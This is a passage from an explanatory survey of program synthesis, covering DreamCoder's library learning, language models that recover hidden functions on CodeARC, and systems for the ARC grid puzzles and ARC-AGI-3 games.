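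On list problems, DreamCoder first learned a filter, then used it to find the largest element, then used that to find the nth largest. After six rounds, it found a program that sorts a list by taking the nth largest number for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. This program has five function calls and took under ten minutes to find. The same program written in the starting operations has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would need more than 10⁷² years to find it. The estimate is for that particular program, and the starting language might contain a shorter way to sort. The program is also slow on long lists because it searches the list again for each position. DreamCoder's objective doesn't include running time.

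### Results by domain

Ellis and colleagues tested DreamCoder in eight domains. The table shows five for which they give success rates. "New" problems are ones the system did not train on.

| Domain | Problems | Tested on | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text editing | 128 for training, 108 for testing | New problems | 79.6% |
| Drawing pictures with a simulated pen | 160, half for testing | New problems | Nearly 100% |
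| Planning block towers | 107, half for testing | New problems | Nearly 100% |
| Formulas from physics and mathematics | 60 | Training problems | 84.3% on average, 93.3% in the best of five runs |
| Basic programming exercises | 20 | Training problems | 100% |

The text-editing test used 108 problems from a 2017 program synthesis competition. Before learning, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of them within ten minutes each. After learning, it solved 79.6%, and the average search time fell from 235 seconds to 40. The best system in the competition, a general solver called CVC4, had solved 82.4% with an hour and eight processors per problem. With the same time and processors, DreamCoder solved 84.3%, which is two more problems. DreamCoder used one learned library for all the problems, whereas the competition supplied a different hand-made set of operations for each. But solvers designed for text, including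 FlashFill, already scored close to the maximum on newer problems from the competition.

The physics test used 60 formulas taken from exam revision sheets. DreamCoder started with arithmetic and general list functions, such as `map`. From numerical data, it learned vector operations such as the inner product, and then a general inverse-square formula that it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force. Its predecessor, EC², solved 81.1% of the problems on average over three runs, so the improvement in this domain was small. The test had no new problems, so it shows that DreamCoder could find a compact vocabulary for these formulas, but not that the vocabulary would help with others.

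The programming exercises began with even less, only twelve basic operations from the LISP of 1959 and a way to define recursive functions. DreamCoder first constructed `fold`, which reduces a list to a single result, and then `unfold`, which builds a list from a starting value. It defined its other recursive functions, including `map`, in terms of these two, as a known style of functional programming does. EC² learned a larger library of less general functions and failed on the harder exercises that combine two lists. This comparison is the clearest evidence that the rewriting step matters. The researchers switched off the network for this experiment, so the result doesn't depend on it.

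### Removing the library or the network

To find out which parts of the system mattered, Ellis and colleagues compared it on new problems in six domains with a version that learned no new functions and a version that had no network. The full system did at least as well as the best alternative in every domain. Its advantage was largest for pictures and towers, where neither reduced version ever solved more than 60% of the problems.

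In one domain, DreamCoder had to find a pattern that describes five strings, and the results show what library learning and the network each contributed. Given telephone numbers such as "(715) 967-2697", the full system found the pattern of three digits in brackets, a space, three digits, a hyphen and four digits. Without library learning, it found a pattern that allowed any character in place of the opening bracket or the hyphen, which generated "?773) 726-6866". Without the network, it found an even looser pattern, which generated "z40192) 51(8".

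The comparisons also included versions that saved whole solutions in the library without extracting their common parts. These did no better than DreamCoder in any domain, so its advantage came from more than reusing saved solutions. A plain enumerative search, which had 24 hours per task and tried up to 400 million programs, also did no better than DreamCoder.

Systems with deeper libraries, in which learned functions call other learned functions, tended to solve more tasks, with a correlation of 0.79. But each data point was one round of learning, and depth and success both tend to increase during training, so the correlation could be high even if depth contributed little. Comparing versions at the same library depth is more informative, and those with a network solved more tasks than those without one.

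### What people still had to supply

The starting operations influence what DreamCoder can learn. For list problems, the researchers supplied `map`, `fold`, a length function and tests for prime and square numbers. When EC² was under review for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, one reviewer noted that the paper did not analyze how the initial operations affected the results, and that the system could have built the length function from the other operations. The LISP experiment started with fewer operations, but it took about five days on 64 processors to learn 20 introductory exercises. Ellis and colleagues conclude that starting from so little is unlikely to be the best approach and suggest beginning with richer resources, such as the standard libraries of existing programming languages.

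The training tasks must also be chosen so that some are easy enough to solve with the starting operations, because the abstraction phase can compress only programs found in the wake phase. The harder tasks must use the same ideas as the easy ones. Functions learned from easy list problems, for example, wouldn't help with hard problems about networks of points. In the domains with new test problems, training typically took about a day on 20 to 100 processors.

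### Stitch, LILO and work since 2025

DreamCoder's compression step took a lot of time and memory, and a system called Stitch greatly reduced both. DreamCoder enumerates rewritings of its programs and then looks for common parts, whereas Stitch builds candidate functions from the top down, guided by the programs it has to compress. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (2022) reports that Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster on DreamCoder's library-learning tasks and used about a hundredth of the memory, while its libraries usually compressed the programs at least as well. Rewriting still has an advantage for functions like `map` that take other functions as inputs, because it can reveal similarities that are not visible in the original programs. Running Stitch on top of a rewriting system recovered many of these functions with less than 2% of the computing time.

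*LILO* (2023) adds a language model to the loop. In each round, the model proposes programs for every task from a prompt that includes the current library and earlier solutions. An enumerative search looks for more programs. A compression step based on Stitch then extracts new functions and rewrites the solutions to use them. The language model then documents each new function, so later prompts contain readable descriptions as well as code.

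Both systems compress only the solutions they have found. If two tasks each have several solutions, a system may find a pair with nothing in common and miss a useful function. *Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) instead studies the problem of determining whether there is a library in which every task has a solution, even one that nobody has found yet. It proves that an algorithm can solve certain versions of this problem, which earlier research on library learning did not do.

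When tasks arrive one at a time, a learner must decide which functions to keep before seeing the next task. A function that compresses past solutions well may be useless for that task. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) studies how people and models based on language models build libraries under this uncertainty.

Library learning has also spread to mathematical proof, where the reusable parts are lemmas, or intermediate results. According to *VeriBase* (2026), LEGO-Prover keeps a growing collection of verified lemmas, and DreamProver uses a wake-sleep process to prove training theorems and turn candidate lemmas into a library for later proofs. *VeriBase* itself is about theorem libraries for checking software, which needs reusable theorems about what pieces of code do as well as the reusable code. A verified lemma is guaranteed to hold in every case it covers,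 whereas DreamCoder extracts its functions from programs tested on only a few examples.

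## Language models asked to recover hidden functions

DreamCoder has to build its library from a handful of operations in every new domain. A language model, a neural network that predicts how a text continues, has already learned from a large body of human code. It can write programs in an ordinary language such as Python, so nobody has to design a small language first, and it can use facts about the world. Li and Ellis show a generated program that uses a table of US states to turn "NY" into "New York". A tool that produces "Janember" lacks this kind of knowledge.

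The usual method is to give the model a prompt that lists the examples as tests, such as `assert edit_text("Ada Lovelace") == "A. Lovelace"`, and ask for a function that passes them. The system samples many programs from the model, runs each one on the examples, discards those that fail, and returns one of the rest at random. The model therefore supplies both the prior over programs and the candidates.

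If each sample is correct with probability q, then K independent samples include at least one correct program with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. With q = 1%, this probability is 63% for 100 samples and 95% for 300. So a model that is wrong 99 times in 100 can still be useful, provided each wrong program fails at least one example. Li and Ellis suggest that language models' tendency to produce many different guesses, including false ones, may even help here.

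### Training on invented problems

When Li and Ellis tested this method in 2024, existing models did poorly without further training. The web contains plenty of code but few runnable functions paired with representative inputs and outputs, so they made their own training data. They started with 50 problems about lists of numbers, 40 about text editing and 200 about drawing with a simulated pen. They showed a few of these at a time to DeepSeekCoder, an open model trained on code, which wrote new programs and inputs in the same style. They ran the programs in a Python interpreter to get the outputs. This produced about 10,000 problems each for lists and text and 32,000 for drawing.

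The researchers then trained versions of DeepSeekCoder with 7 billion and 33 billion parameters (adjustable weights) to write the program from only its inputs and outputs. This is similar to DreamCoder's dreaming phase, except that a language model writes the practice problems, while DreamCoder generates them by randomly combining library functions.

On 77 list problems with ten examples each, the trained model solved more than GPT-4 and more than the best symbolic search systems from an earlier study. On text editing it reached 82% (see the section on FlashFill). For the drawing problems, the researchers converted each picture into 32 rows of 32 digits, each recording how much of a small square was black. The model solved 90% of the test pictures, more than DreamCoder, which introduced the first version of these problems, and more than LILO, which also received a written description of each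 picture.

The model almost never got a program right on the first try. It needed tens or hundreds of samples, which took a few minutes per problem on one graphics processor, far longer than FlashFill takes. An enumerative search has to try far more than a few hundred programs, but Li and Ellis still consider models of this size impractical for most people who want to make a quick edit on a laptop.

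### What makes a problem hard for a language model

The trained models did worse when the test problems differed from the training problems. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 76% of a set of difficult text-editing problems after training on problems modelled on others from the same collection. It solved 59% when its training problems came from an easier collection.

Li and Ellis partly closed such gaps by letting the model practise on the new kind of problem without seeing any solutions. They added each working program it found to the starting set, generated new training data and trained again. This raised accuracy by around ten percentage points or more in every domain, and roughly tripled the number of drawings solved among those that needed longer programs than the ones in training. However, the model improved only on drawings similar to ones it could already solve occasionally. Like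 DreamCoder, it needed problems of intermediate difficulty to get from easy ones to hard ones.

Program length largely determines how difficult a problem is for a system that enumerates programs. Li and Ellis tested whether this also holds for language models by comparing the computation needed for each problem with the program's length, its improbability before the model sees the examples, and its improbability afterwards. Only the improbability afterwards predicted the computation well.

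That result is partly true by construction, since a program with probability q takes 1/q samples on average to appear. But it also shows that the model uses the examples to decide what to write. If the model had ignored them and sampled typical programs until one happened to fit, the solution's probability before the model saw the examples would have predicted difficulty just as well. Nobody can yet explain why the model gives a particular problem's solution a high or low probability, whereas researchers can usually trace FlashFill's failures to something missing from its language.

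### Genetic programming on the same examples

Genetic programming, an older method, has difficulty with different problems than language models do. It keeps a pool of programs, favours those that do best on the examples, changes them at random and repeats. *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (Hernandez, Saini and colleagues, 2025) compared PushGP, a genetic programming system, with a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 25 programming tasks. Each system had 100 attempts per task, with 200 examples and no description of the task. An attempt succeeded if its program passed all of these examples and 2,000 others.

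PushGP solved 17 tasks at least once and GPT-4o solved 15. Both solved ten of the same tasks, so together they solved 22. PushGP succeeded in 75 attempts at returning the middle of a string, compared with 9 for GPT-4o. PushGP never succeeded at reversing every word of five or more letters, while GPT-4o succeeded in 52 attempts. With 50 examples instead of 200, each system solved 14 tasks.

PushGP's lead of two tasks is weak evidence that it is better. It solved seven tasks that GPT-4o did not, but it solved five of those in at most three of 100 attempts. PushGP could also test up to 1.2 million programs in each attempt (a pool of 1,000 over 1,200 generations), while GPT-4o wrote a single program and could not correct it. On the other hand, the comparison leaves out the enormous amount of computation used to train GPT-4o. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that they did not equalise computation.

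The stronger finding is that the successes overlap little. None of GPT-4o's 100 programs for the ten tasks it failed was correct, so sampling more answers and filtering them would not have helped with those tasks without more than 100 samples. Adding a description in words to the 200 examples raised GPT-4o's total from 15 tasks to 18.

### CodeARC: 1,114 hidden functions

The examples in these tests were fixed in advance, but *CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) lets the model choose some of its examples. The benchmark contains 1,114 Python functions, between 2 and 74 lines long, from three public collections of programming problems. The model sees ten input-output pairs and can then request the output for inputs of its choice, up to 30 pairs in total. This resembles reverse engineering, where someone can run a program but cannot read its source code.

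The model also has two chances to submit a program for checking. Each time, two testing tools search for an input on which the program and the hidden function differ. If they find one, the model receives it and can revise its program.

The table shows the share of functions that some of the 18 models recovered. In one version of the test, every function had the uninformative name "solution". In the other, the model saw the original name, such as "is_palindrome".

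| Model | Names hidden | Names shown |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 52.7% | 59.5% |
| o1-mini | 47.7% | 53.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.3% | 49.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.8% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o | 28.7% | 37.8% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 26.7% | 38.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.8% | 11.0% |

The top three are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. But another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, scored only 15.4% with names hidden. The strongest models tested came out in late 2024 and early 2025, and much more capable ones have followed, so 52.7% is not an upper limit for current models.

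A function's name describes it in words, so only the version with hidden names is strictly programming by example. Hiding the names lowered o3-mini's success rate by 6.8 percentage points, or about 76 functions. Weaker models depended on the names more, and Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer than half as many functions without them. The gap does not show how much the models relied on memory, because the functions come from public collections that may have been in the training data, and a model could recognise a familiar function from its examples alone.

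Wei and colleagues also measured how often ten examples were too few. Across both versions of the test, o3-mini's first program fit the ten initial examples in 67.6% of cases but passed the check in only 38.9%, so more than four in ten of the programs that fit the examples were wrong. Raising the limit on examples from 10 to 30 increased o3-mini's final success rate from 51.3% to 56.1%, averaged over both versions.

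Some of the errors would matter little to a user. One hidden function tested whether a list contained duplicates by putting its elements into a Python set. A model wrote a program that compared the elements in pairs and gave the same answers on the examples. The checker then found a list whose elements Python does not allow in a set. The hidden function stopped with an error on that list and the model's program did not, so the model had to rewrite its program to fail in the same way.

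### Choosing the most informative question

CodeARC lets the model choose the inputs, whereas Chan and Cotterell's algorithm calculates which input would be most informative. It samples 64 programs, discards those that contradict the known examples, and runs the rest on 64 test inputs. It groups programs that produce the same outputs on all the test inputs, even if their code differs. It then requests the correct output for the input that is expected to most reduce the uncertainty about which group is right.

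Suppose the only example so far is [1, 2, 3] → [3, 2, 1], and ten samples fit it. Four reverse the list, three sort it from largest to smallest, two swap the first and last elements, and one subtracts each number from 4. In the first round every surviving sample counts equally, so the groups have shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The table compares three inputs the algorithm could query.

| Program | Share | [5] | [2, 9, 4] | [2, 9, 4, 7] |
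|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 0.4 | [5] | [4, 9, 2] | [7, 4, 9, 2] |
| Sort from largest to smallest | 0.3 | [5] | [9, 4, 2] | [9, 7, 4, 2] |
| Swap first and last | 0.2 | [5] | [4, 9, 2] | [7, 9, 4, 2] |
| Subtract from 4 | 0.1 | [−1] | [2, −5, 0] | [2, −5, 0, −3] |
| Expected gain | | 0.47 bits | 1.30 bits | 1.85 bits |

The algorithm measures uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p runs over the shares. Before the question, the entropy is 1.85 bits. If the algorithm asks about [2, 9, 4], there is a 0.6 chance that the answer is [4, 9, 2], which would leave four reversals and two swaps, with an entropy of 0.92 bits. Either of the other answers would leave a single group and no uncertainty. The expected entropy after the question is therefore 0.6 × 0.92 = 0.55 bits, and the expected gain is 1.85 − 0.55 = 1.30 bits.

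The gain always equals the entropy of the predicted answers, which is quicker to calculate. For [2, 9, 4], the answers have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which again gives 1.30 bits. The four-element list is the best choice because all four groups predict different outputs. If the user replies [7, 9, 4, 2], only the two swaps remain possible.

The algorithm stops as soon as one group holds more than half of the total share, which can be too early. If it had queried [2, 9, 4] and received [4, 9, 2], reversal would have made up four of the six remaining samples. The algorithm would then have returned reversal, even if the user wanted the swap.

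Chan and Cotterell prove a limit on the number of questions. Suppose no answer to any question has a predicted probability above 2^(−γ). Each answer then multiplies the share of the right group by at least 2^γ. If that group starts with a share p of at most one half, the algorithm stops after at most

⌊(1/γ) × log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1

questions, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With γ = 1 and p = 1/1,000, the limit is nine, because nine doublings bring the share to 51%. By comparison, it takes about 300 random examples to have a 95% chance of exposing a program that is wrong on 1% of inputs, and the user would have to supply all 300 outputs. The algorithm also needs many test inputs to make the error bound of the first section small, but it only has to run the candidate programs on them. The user answers only the questions.

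The limit guarantees that the algorithm stops, but the algorithm can still return a wrong group. This happens exactly when a wrong group started with a larger share than the right one and fits every answer given.

### Gains, and an overconfident prior

Chan and Cotterell tested the algorithm on CodeARC with hidden names, using six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. In the CodeARC agent, the same model chose its own inputs and could submit two programs for checking, while the algorithm got no checks before its final answer. These are the results with ten starting examples.

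| Model | Accuracy, agent | Accuracy, algorithm | Examples seen, agent | Examples seen, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 12.5% | 17.6% | 28 | 25 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 14.2% | 27.3% | 27 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.6% | 32.2% | 28 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 29.9% | 41.5% | 19 | 20 |
| Olmo3-7B | 11.3% | 33.2% | 21 | 20 |
| Ministral-8B | 26.4% | 22.6% | 23 | 24 |

Olmo3-7B gained the most, 22 percentage points, while Ministral-8B did worse with the algorithm. The experiment does not show whether much stronger models would gain as much.

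Choosing the most informative questions hardly changed which functions the algorithm could recover. With one starting example, Olmo3-7B recovered 6% of the functions as an agent. Sampling programs and returning one from the largest group, without asking any questions, raised this to 16%. Asking questions raised it to 24%, but randomly chosen questions did just as well as the most informative ones. Choosing the most informative questions saved about one example per run, which could matter to a person who has to work out each answer.

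Two kinds of failure explain most of the remaining errors. In 13% to 49% of runs with one starting example, depending on the model, no sampled program fit all the answers. In another 34% to 63%, the algorithm returned a wrong program. It often did so quickly, since runs that returned a program used an average of only 2.3 to 2.7 examples, including the starting one.

If the shares were accurate probabilities, more than half of the programs the algorithm settled on should have been right. In fact, 28% were right for Olmo3-7B and 48% for Qwen2.5-32B, the best model. Rare inputs found by the checker may explain part of the gap, but Chan and Cotterell also compared the initial shares directly with the hidden functions and found that, for every model, the largest group was right far less often than its share implied. The models kept writing the same plausible but wrong program, and the algorithm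 counted the repetition as evidence that the program was right.

Drawing more samples helps because the right program is more likely to be among them. Accuracy was still rising at 256 samples, the most the researchers tried. They also note that CodeARC's functions may not be the ones people would find most plausible, so the models' priors could suit ordinary users better than they suit this benchmark.

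### Using the rows that need filling

CodeARC, like Chan and Cotterell's algorithm, needs something that can answer questions about the hidden function. A spreadsheet user may not want to answer any, but the spreadsheet already contains the rows the program has to fill. *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (Lee, Koo and colleagues, 2025) presents SYNTRA, a system that uses these rows to choose between programs.

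FlashFill would leave the user to choose between "M. Ann Evans" and "M. Evans" for Mary Ann Evans. SYNTRA instead gives a language model the examples, the row and the two candidate outputs, and the model picks one. SYNTRA then drops every program that disagrees with that choice and repeats the process until the remaining programs agree on all the rows.

Like Socrates, SYNTRA picks the question that eliminates the most candidates in the worst case, but each of its questions is about a row of the spreadsheet. Lee and colleagues report that this rule led to half as many avoidable calls to the model as picking rows at random.

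The language model could also fill in every row without a program, but this becomes slower and less accurate as the number of rows grows, whereas a program can process thousands of rows with little compute. The system needs a varied set of programs to choose from, and repeated sampling from a strong model tends to produce near-copies. Lee and colleagues therefore ask the model to list several different algorithms first, then write code for each.

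They tested SYNTRA on text editing, Python functions with a description in words, one-dimensional versions of the grid puzzles in the next section, and rules for a simple simulated world. In the text-editing test, the system had to fill in four rows after seeing one example. They report that accuracy nearly tripled in the best case, an increase of 196%.

SYNTRA replaces the user's answer with a language model's prediction of it. The model can detect a date or an abbreviation that looks wrong, but it can't determine whether a particular user wants to keep middle names. One wrong choice eliminates the right program, and SYNTRA has no later step to restore it.

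## The ARC puzzles: inferring a rule from a few grids

The grid puzzles that Lee and colleagues reduced to one dimension come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows usually two to five pairs of coloured input and output grids, and one more input grid. The solver has to infer the rule that turns inputs into outputs and produce the missing grid with every cell correct. Grids have up to 30 cells per side and ten colours, which programs represent as digits. Here is a small puzzle of this kind, with 0 for an empty cell.

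```
Example 1          Example 2          Test
0 3 0    0 0 0     2 0 0    0 0 0     7 0 0    ? ? ?
0 0 0 -> 0 0 0     0 0 4 -> 0 0 0     5 0 0 -> ? ? ?
0 0 0    0 3 0     0 0 0    2 0 4     0 0 6    ? ? ?
```

Turning the grid upside down fits example 1 but not example 2. Most people would conclude that the coloured tiles fall to the bottom. But the test has two tiles in the same column, and neither example shows what happens then, so several rules remain possible.

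| Rule that fits both examples | Test output, row by row |
|---|---|
| Tiles fall and stack up | 0 0 0 / 7 0 0 / 5 0 6 |
| Sort each column by colour number | 0 0 0 / 5 0 0 / 7 0 6 |
| Tiles drop to the bottom row, and the lowest hides the others | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 5 0 6 |

A preference for short programs leads to the wrong rule here. In Python, `sorted(column)` sorts a column by colour number. Making the tiles fall requires the longer `sorted(column, key=bool)`, which moves the empty cells to the top and keeps the tiles in their original order. People reject the shorter program because they know that colours have no natural order and that solid things pile up.

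### A test of learning something new

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) summarises Chollet's aim as measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills when its experience and prior knowledge are limited. A chess program can play very well after millions of practice games and still be unable to learn anything else, so its skill at chess reveals little about how fast it learns. Each ARC puzzle therefore has a different rule. The rules are meant to require only elementary "core knowledge", such as symmetry, counting and gravity, and no facts that a system could have memorised from the internet.

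The puzzles are easier for people than for most machines, but not trivial. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of the original version. The average person scores about 60% on a public set of 400 puzzles.

### Writing the rule or predicting the answer

There are two ways to solve an ARC puzzle, induction and transduction. Induction means finding a program that turns each example input into its output, then running it on the test input. Transduction means predicting the test output directly from the examples, without writing down a rule. Only an inductive system can check its programs on the examples, but it may find none that fits, whereas a transductive system always has an answer.

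*Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods under equal conditions. The researchers wrote Python solutions to 100 ARC training puzzles by hand, each with a description in words and a second program that generated new input grids. Language models then varied and recombined these into 100,000 new puzzles. The researchers trained one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to write the program for a puzzle, and another to write the output grid.

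They tested both methods on the 400 public validation puzzles, with two attempts at each. They also combined the two, using transduction only when no sampled program fit the examples. For the larger version in the table, they trained on up to 400,000 puzzles and sampled 20,000 programs per test puzzle. For transduction, they also briefly retrained the model on each test puzzle and compared its predictions across altered copies of the puzzle.

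| Method | First version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 18.8% | 38.0% |
| Transduction | 15.3% | 43.0% |
| Induction, then transduction | 26.5% | 56.8% |

In the first version, transduction alone solved 61 puzzles. The combination solved about 31 more than induction did, so about half of transduction's successes came on puzzles where induction had found no program. Two models trained from different random starting points might also solve different puzzles by luck, so Li and colleagues trained many copies of each kind to rule this out. Inductive models tended to solve the same puzzles as one another, and so did transductive models, but the two kinds did not tend to solve the same puzzles.

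Induction did better at counting and other exact computations, and at puzzles that combine several concepts, while transduction did better at perceptual judgments, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or vertical. Counting cells is easy to program, but recognising every shape a person would call horizontal is hard.

About 9% of the programs that fit the examples gave the wrong test output. The share was much higher in CodeARC, whose checker searched for any input that made a program fail. An ARC program only has to produce the right output on one or a few more grids, so it can pass with the wrong rule.

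Induction also depended heavily on the amount of search. When Li and colleagues cut the sample to a few hundred programs per puzzle to meet a competition's computing limits, induction solved 14% of the public puzzles and 4% of the private ones. Transduction, also scaled down, solved 32% and 18%.

Li and colleagues trained their system on 400,000 puzzles, though ARC is meant to test learning from few examples. They argue that their real training data were the 160 solutions they eventually wrote by hand, and they compare the rest to the invented tasks in DreamCoder's dreaming phase. They concede that the system doesn't discover the knowledge in those solutions for itself, so its scores partly measure how well the researchers chose and solved those 160 puzzles.

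### From hand-built search to language models

The first successful ARC systems searched for programs in a domain-specific language. Johan Wind won the first public competition in 2020 with a program that tried chains of hand-written grid operations until one fit the examples. Li and colleagues list his system at 39% on the public validation puzzles, though he had looked at those puzzles while designing it. Scores then rose slowly for several years.

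In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt replaced the hand-built language with Python. Instead of enumerating programs, he sampled them from GPT-4o and filtered the results. His system reached 42% on the same 400 puzzles without further training the model, according to Li and colleagues. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that the best systems using only induction or only transduction scored around 40% that year, and that every top score came from combining the two.

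Evolutionary methods revise programs as well as sampling them. SOAR, by Julien Pourcel and colleagues, uses a language model in an evolutionary search for programs, then trains the model on the record of that search. ARC Prize, the non-profit that now runs the benchmark, reports that SOAR solved up to 52% of the original puzzles using open models, without a hand-built language or a set of human solutions.

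The foundation introduced a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, partly because brute-force search could solve too many of the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. It kept only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved. Leaderboards therefore give the human panel a score of 100%, but this is not a typical person's score, since two to ten people attempted each puzzle and some may have failed.

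Search without a neural network still works on some of these puzzles. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes an evolutionary search for programs that compress the examples. By their own measurement, it solved 13.3% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles in about 30 seconds of processor time each.

### How Land's system chooses an answer

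Johan Land, an independent researcher, built a system that held the highest verified score on ARC-AGI-2 in February 2026. When a puzzle defeats the best models, their most common answer is usually wrong, so the system produces up to 29 candidate answers in ways likely to lead to different mistakes, then has a language model compare them.

Eight candidates come from models that are given the grids as text, ten from models that are given a picture of the puzzle, and the other eleven from models that write a program, which the system runs to get the output grid. Land distorts the pictures slightly because exact ones gave worse results, possibly by leading the models back to reasoning about one cell at a time. Most candidates come from GPT-5.2, and the rest from Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. If the early candidates agree strongly, the system skips the more expensive ones.

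Three copies of GPT-5.2 then act as judges. Each reads all the candidates in full, including their reasoning and code, and gives two points to its first choice and one point to its second. A judge may also propose a grid that no candidate produced. The two grids with the most points become the system's two attempts.

Suppose the three judges rank the three rules for the falling-tiles puzzle. Two put stacking first, but one of them puts sorting second and the other puts hiding second. The third puts hiding first and stacking second. Stacking gets 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 points, hiding gets 3 and sorting gets 1, so the system submits the stacking and hiding grids.

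Land had also tried a judge that scored whether each candidate's reasoning was logical. This failed because a rule can be logical on the examples and still miss something new in the test grid, such as two tiles in one column. A majority vote would discard a correct answer that only one candidate had found. On the 167 test grids in the public evaluation set, the judges chose correctly on seven more grids than a majority vote did, a gain of about four percentage points. Most of the system's success therefore came from good candidates.

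ARC Prize verified that Land's system scored 72.9% on puzzles he had not seen, at $38.99 per puzzle. The best single model on the leaderboard, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 54.2% at $15.72 per puzzle. Land himself measured 76.1% on the public puzzles, but he had used those puzzles to tune the system.

ARC Prize (2025) called "refinement loops", in which a system repeatedly improves an answer, the main development of 2025. Land reports that iterative refinement made his system worse, because the candidates became too similar. The exception was program writing, where a model could run its code and fix the errors. A failed test gives a model new information, which rereading its own reasoning may not. The verified run didn't allow this debugging, so the models had to write each program in one go.

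The system still failed on one puzzle that a person might describe as spaceships with particles near the exhaust. The particles have to move to the nose and extend the ship in its direction of travel. All 29 candidates were wrong, so the judges had no correct answer to choose.

Land expected newer models to match his system at lower cost. By the time ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the news site The Decoder was calling both earlier versions effectively saturated, meaning the best systems scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them.

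### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed examples with small turn-based games. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has up to seven actions. It is not told what the actions do or how to win, so it must explore to find out. Each public game has six to ten levels. An agent scores higher by completing more levels and by using fewer actions compared with people playing for the first time.

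The grid puzzles come with examples someone has already chosen, but in the game the agent creates its own, since every action pairs a situation with its result. The game works like the oracle in CodeARC, except that the agent can query only its current situation and every query counts against its score.

At launch, every frontier model scored below 1%. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two very different scores for OpenAI's newest model on non-public games. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes observations to a model, stores its memory and carries out its actions. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. The table shows the score and total cost at four reasoning settings.

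| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

More reasoning made the runs cheaper because the model needed fewer actions. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the 99.9% score. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that this score relied on a harness that rival developers can't use. The 62.7% is therefore safer for comparing models from different companies. The higher score is still informative because the harness gave the model none of the games' rules. It let the model keep what it had already worked out, as a human player can.

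OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the improvement to settings that preserve the model's reasoning and condense its history. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

### Schema: writing a program of the game

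An agent can also store what it has learned as a program. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which a language model writes a program that predicts what the game will do. The program takes the current screen, an action and its own record of the game so far, and returns the predicted next screen and an updated record.

The harness replays every action taken so far and lists the ones whose results the program predicted wrongly. The model revises the program until the list is empty, or as short as it can make it. It then searches inside the program for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, which uses no actions in the real game. The harness carries out this plan one action at a time and stops as soon as the real screen differs from the prediction. In one game, the program predicted that a key would stay orange, but the key turned blue. The program lacked the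 rule that an object on the board changes the key's colour, and the model could now add it.

The researchers tested Schema on the 25 public games. They compared it with the models' usual coding tools, which let a model keep notes and run code but don't require it to write a program of the game.

| Model | Usual coding tools | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
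| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |

With Fable 5, Schema won all 25 games and used 57% as many actions as the human baseline. These scores are not comparable with ARC Prize's figures for Astra, because Zeng and colleagues ran the tests themselves on games that anyone can study in advance. The gain within each row is better evidence, because both scores in a row come from the same model and games.

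### How much the program contributes

Zeng and colleagues also tested Schema with Opus 4.8 on the ten games that took people the most actions, removing parts of Schema one at a time.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 72.9% |
| No replay of past actions | 62.3% |
| No search for plans inside the program | 59.2% |
| Rules written in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No stopping when a prediction fails | 52.4% |

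Replacing the program with prose lowered the score by 14 points, the most direct measurement here of what an explicit program adds. Ignoring failed predictions lowered the score even more. In one game, the agent assumed it could reuse a refuelling station, continued for 42 actions after the first wrong prediction, and ran out of energy. The test covered only ten games and one model, so the order of the four reduced versions could easily change.

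A program also makes a long search practical. One level required fitting pieces together while one of them grew. The agent with prose notes kept going back over the rules and needed 1,219 actions, while the agent with a program listed the possible arrangements by computer and needed 279.

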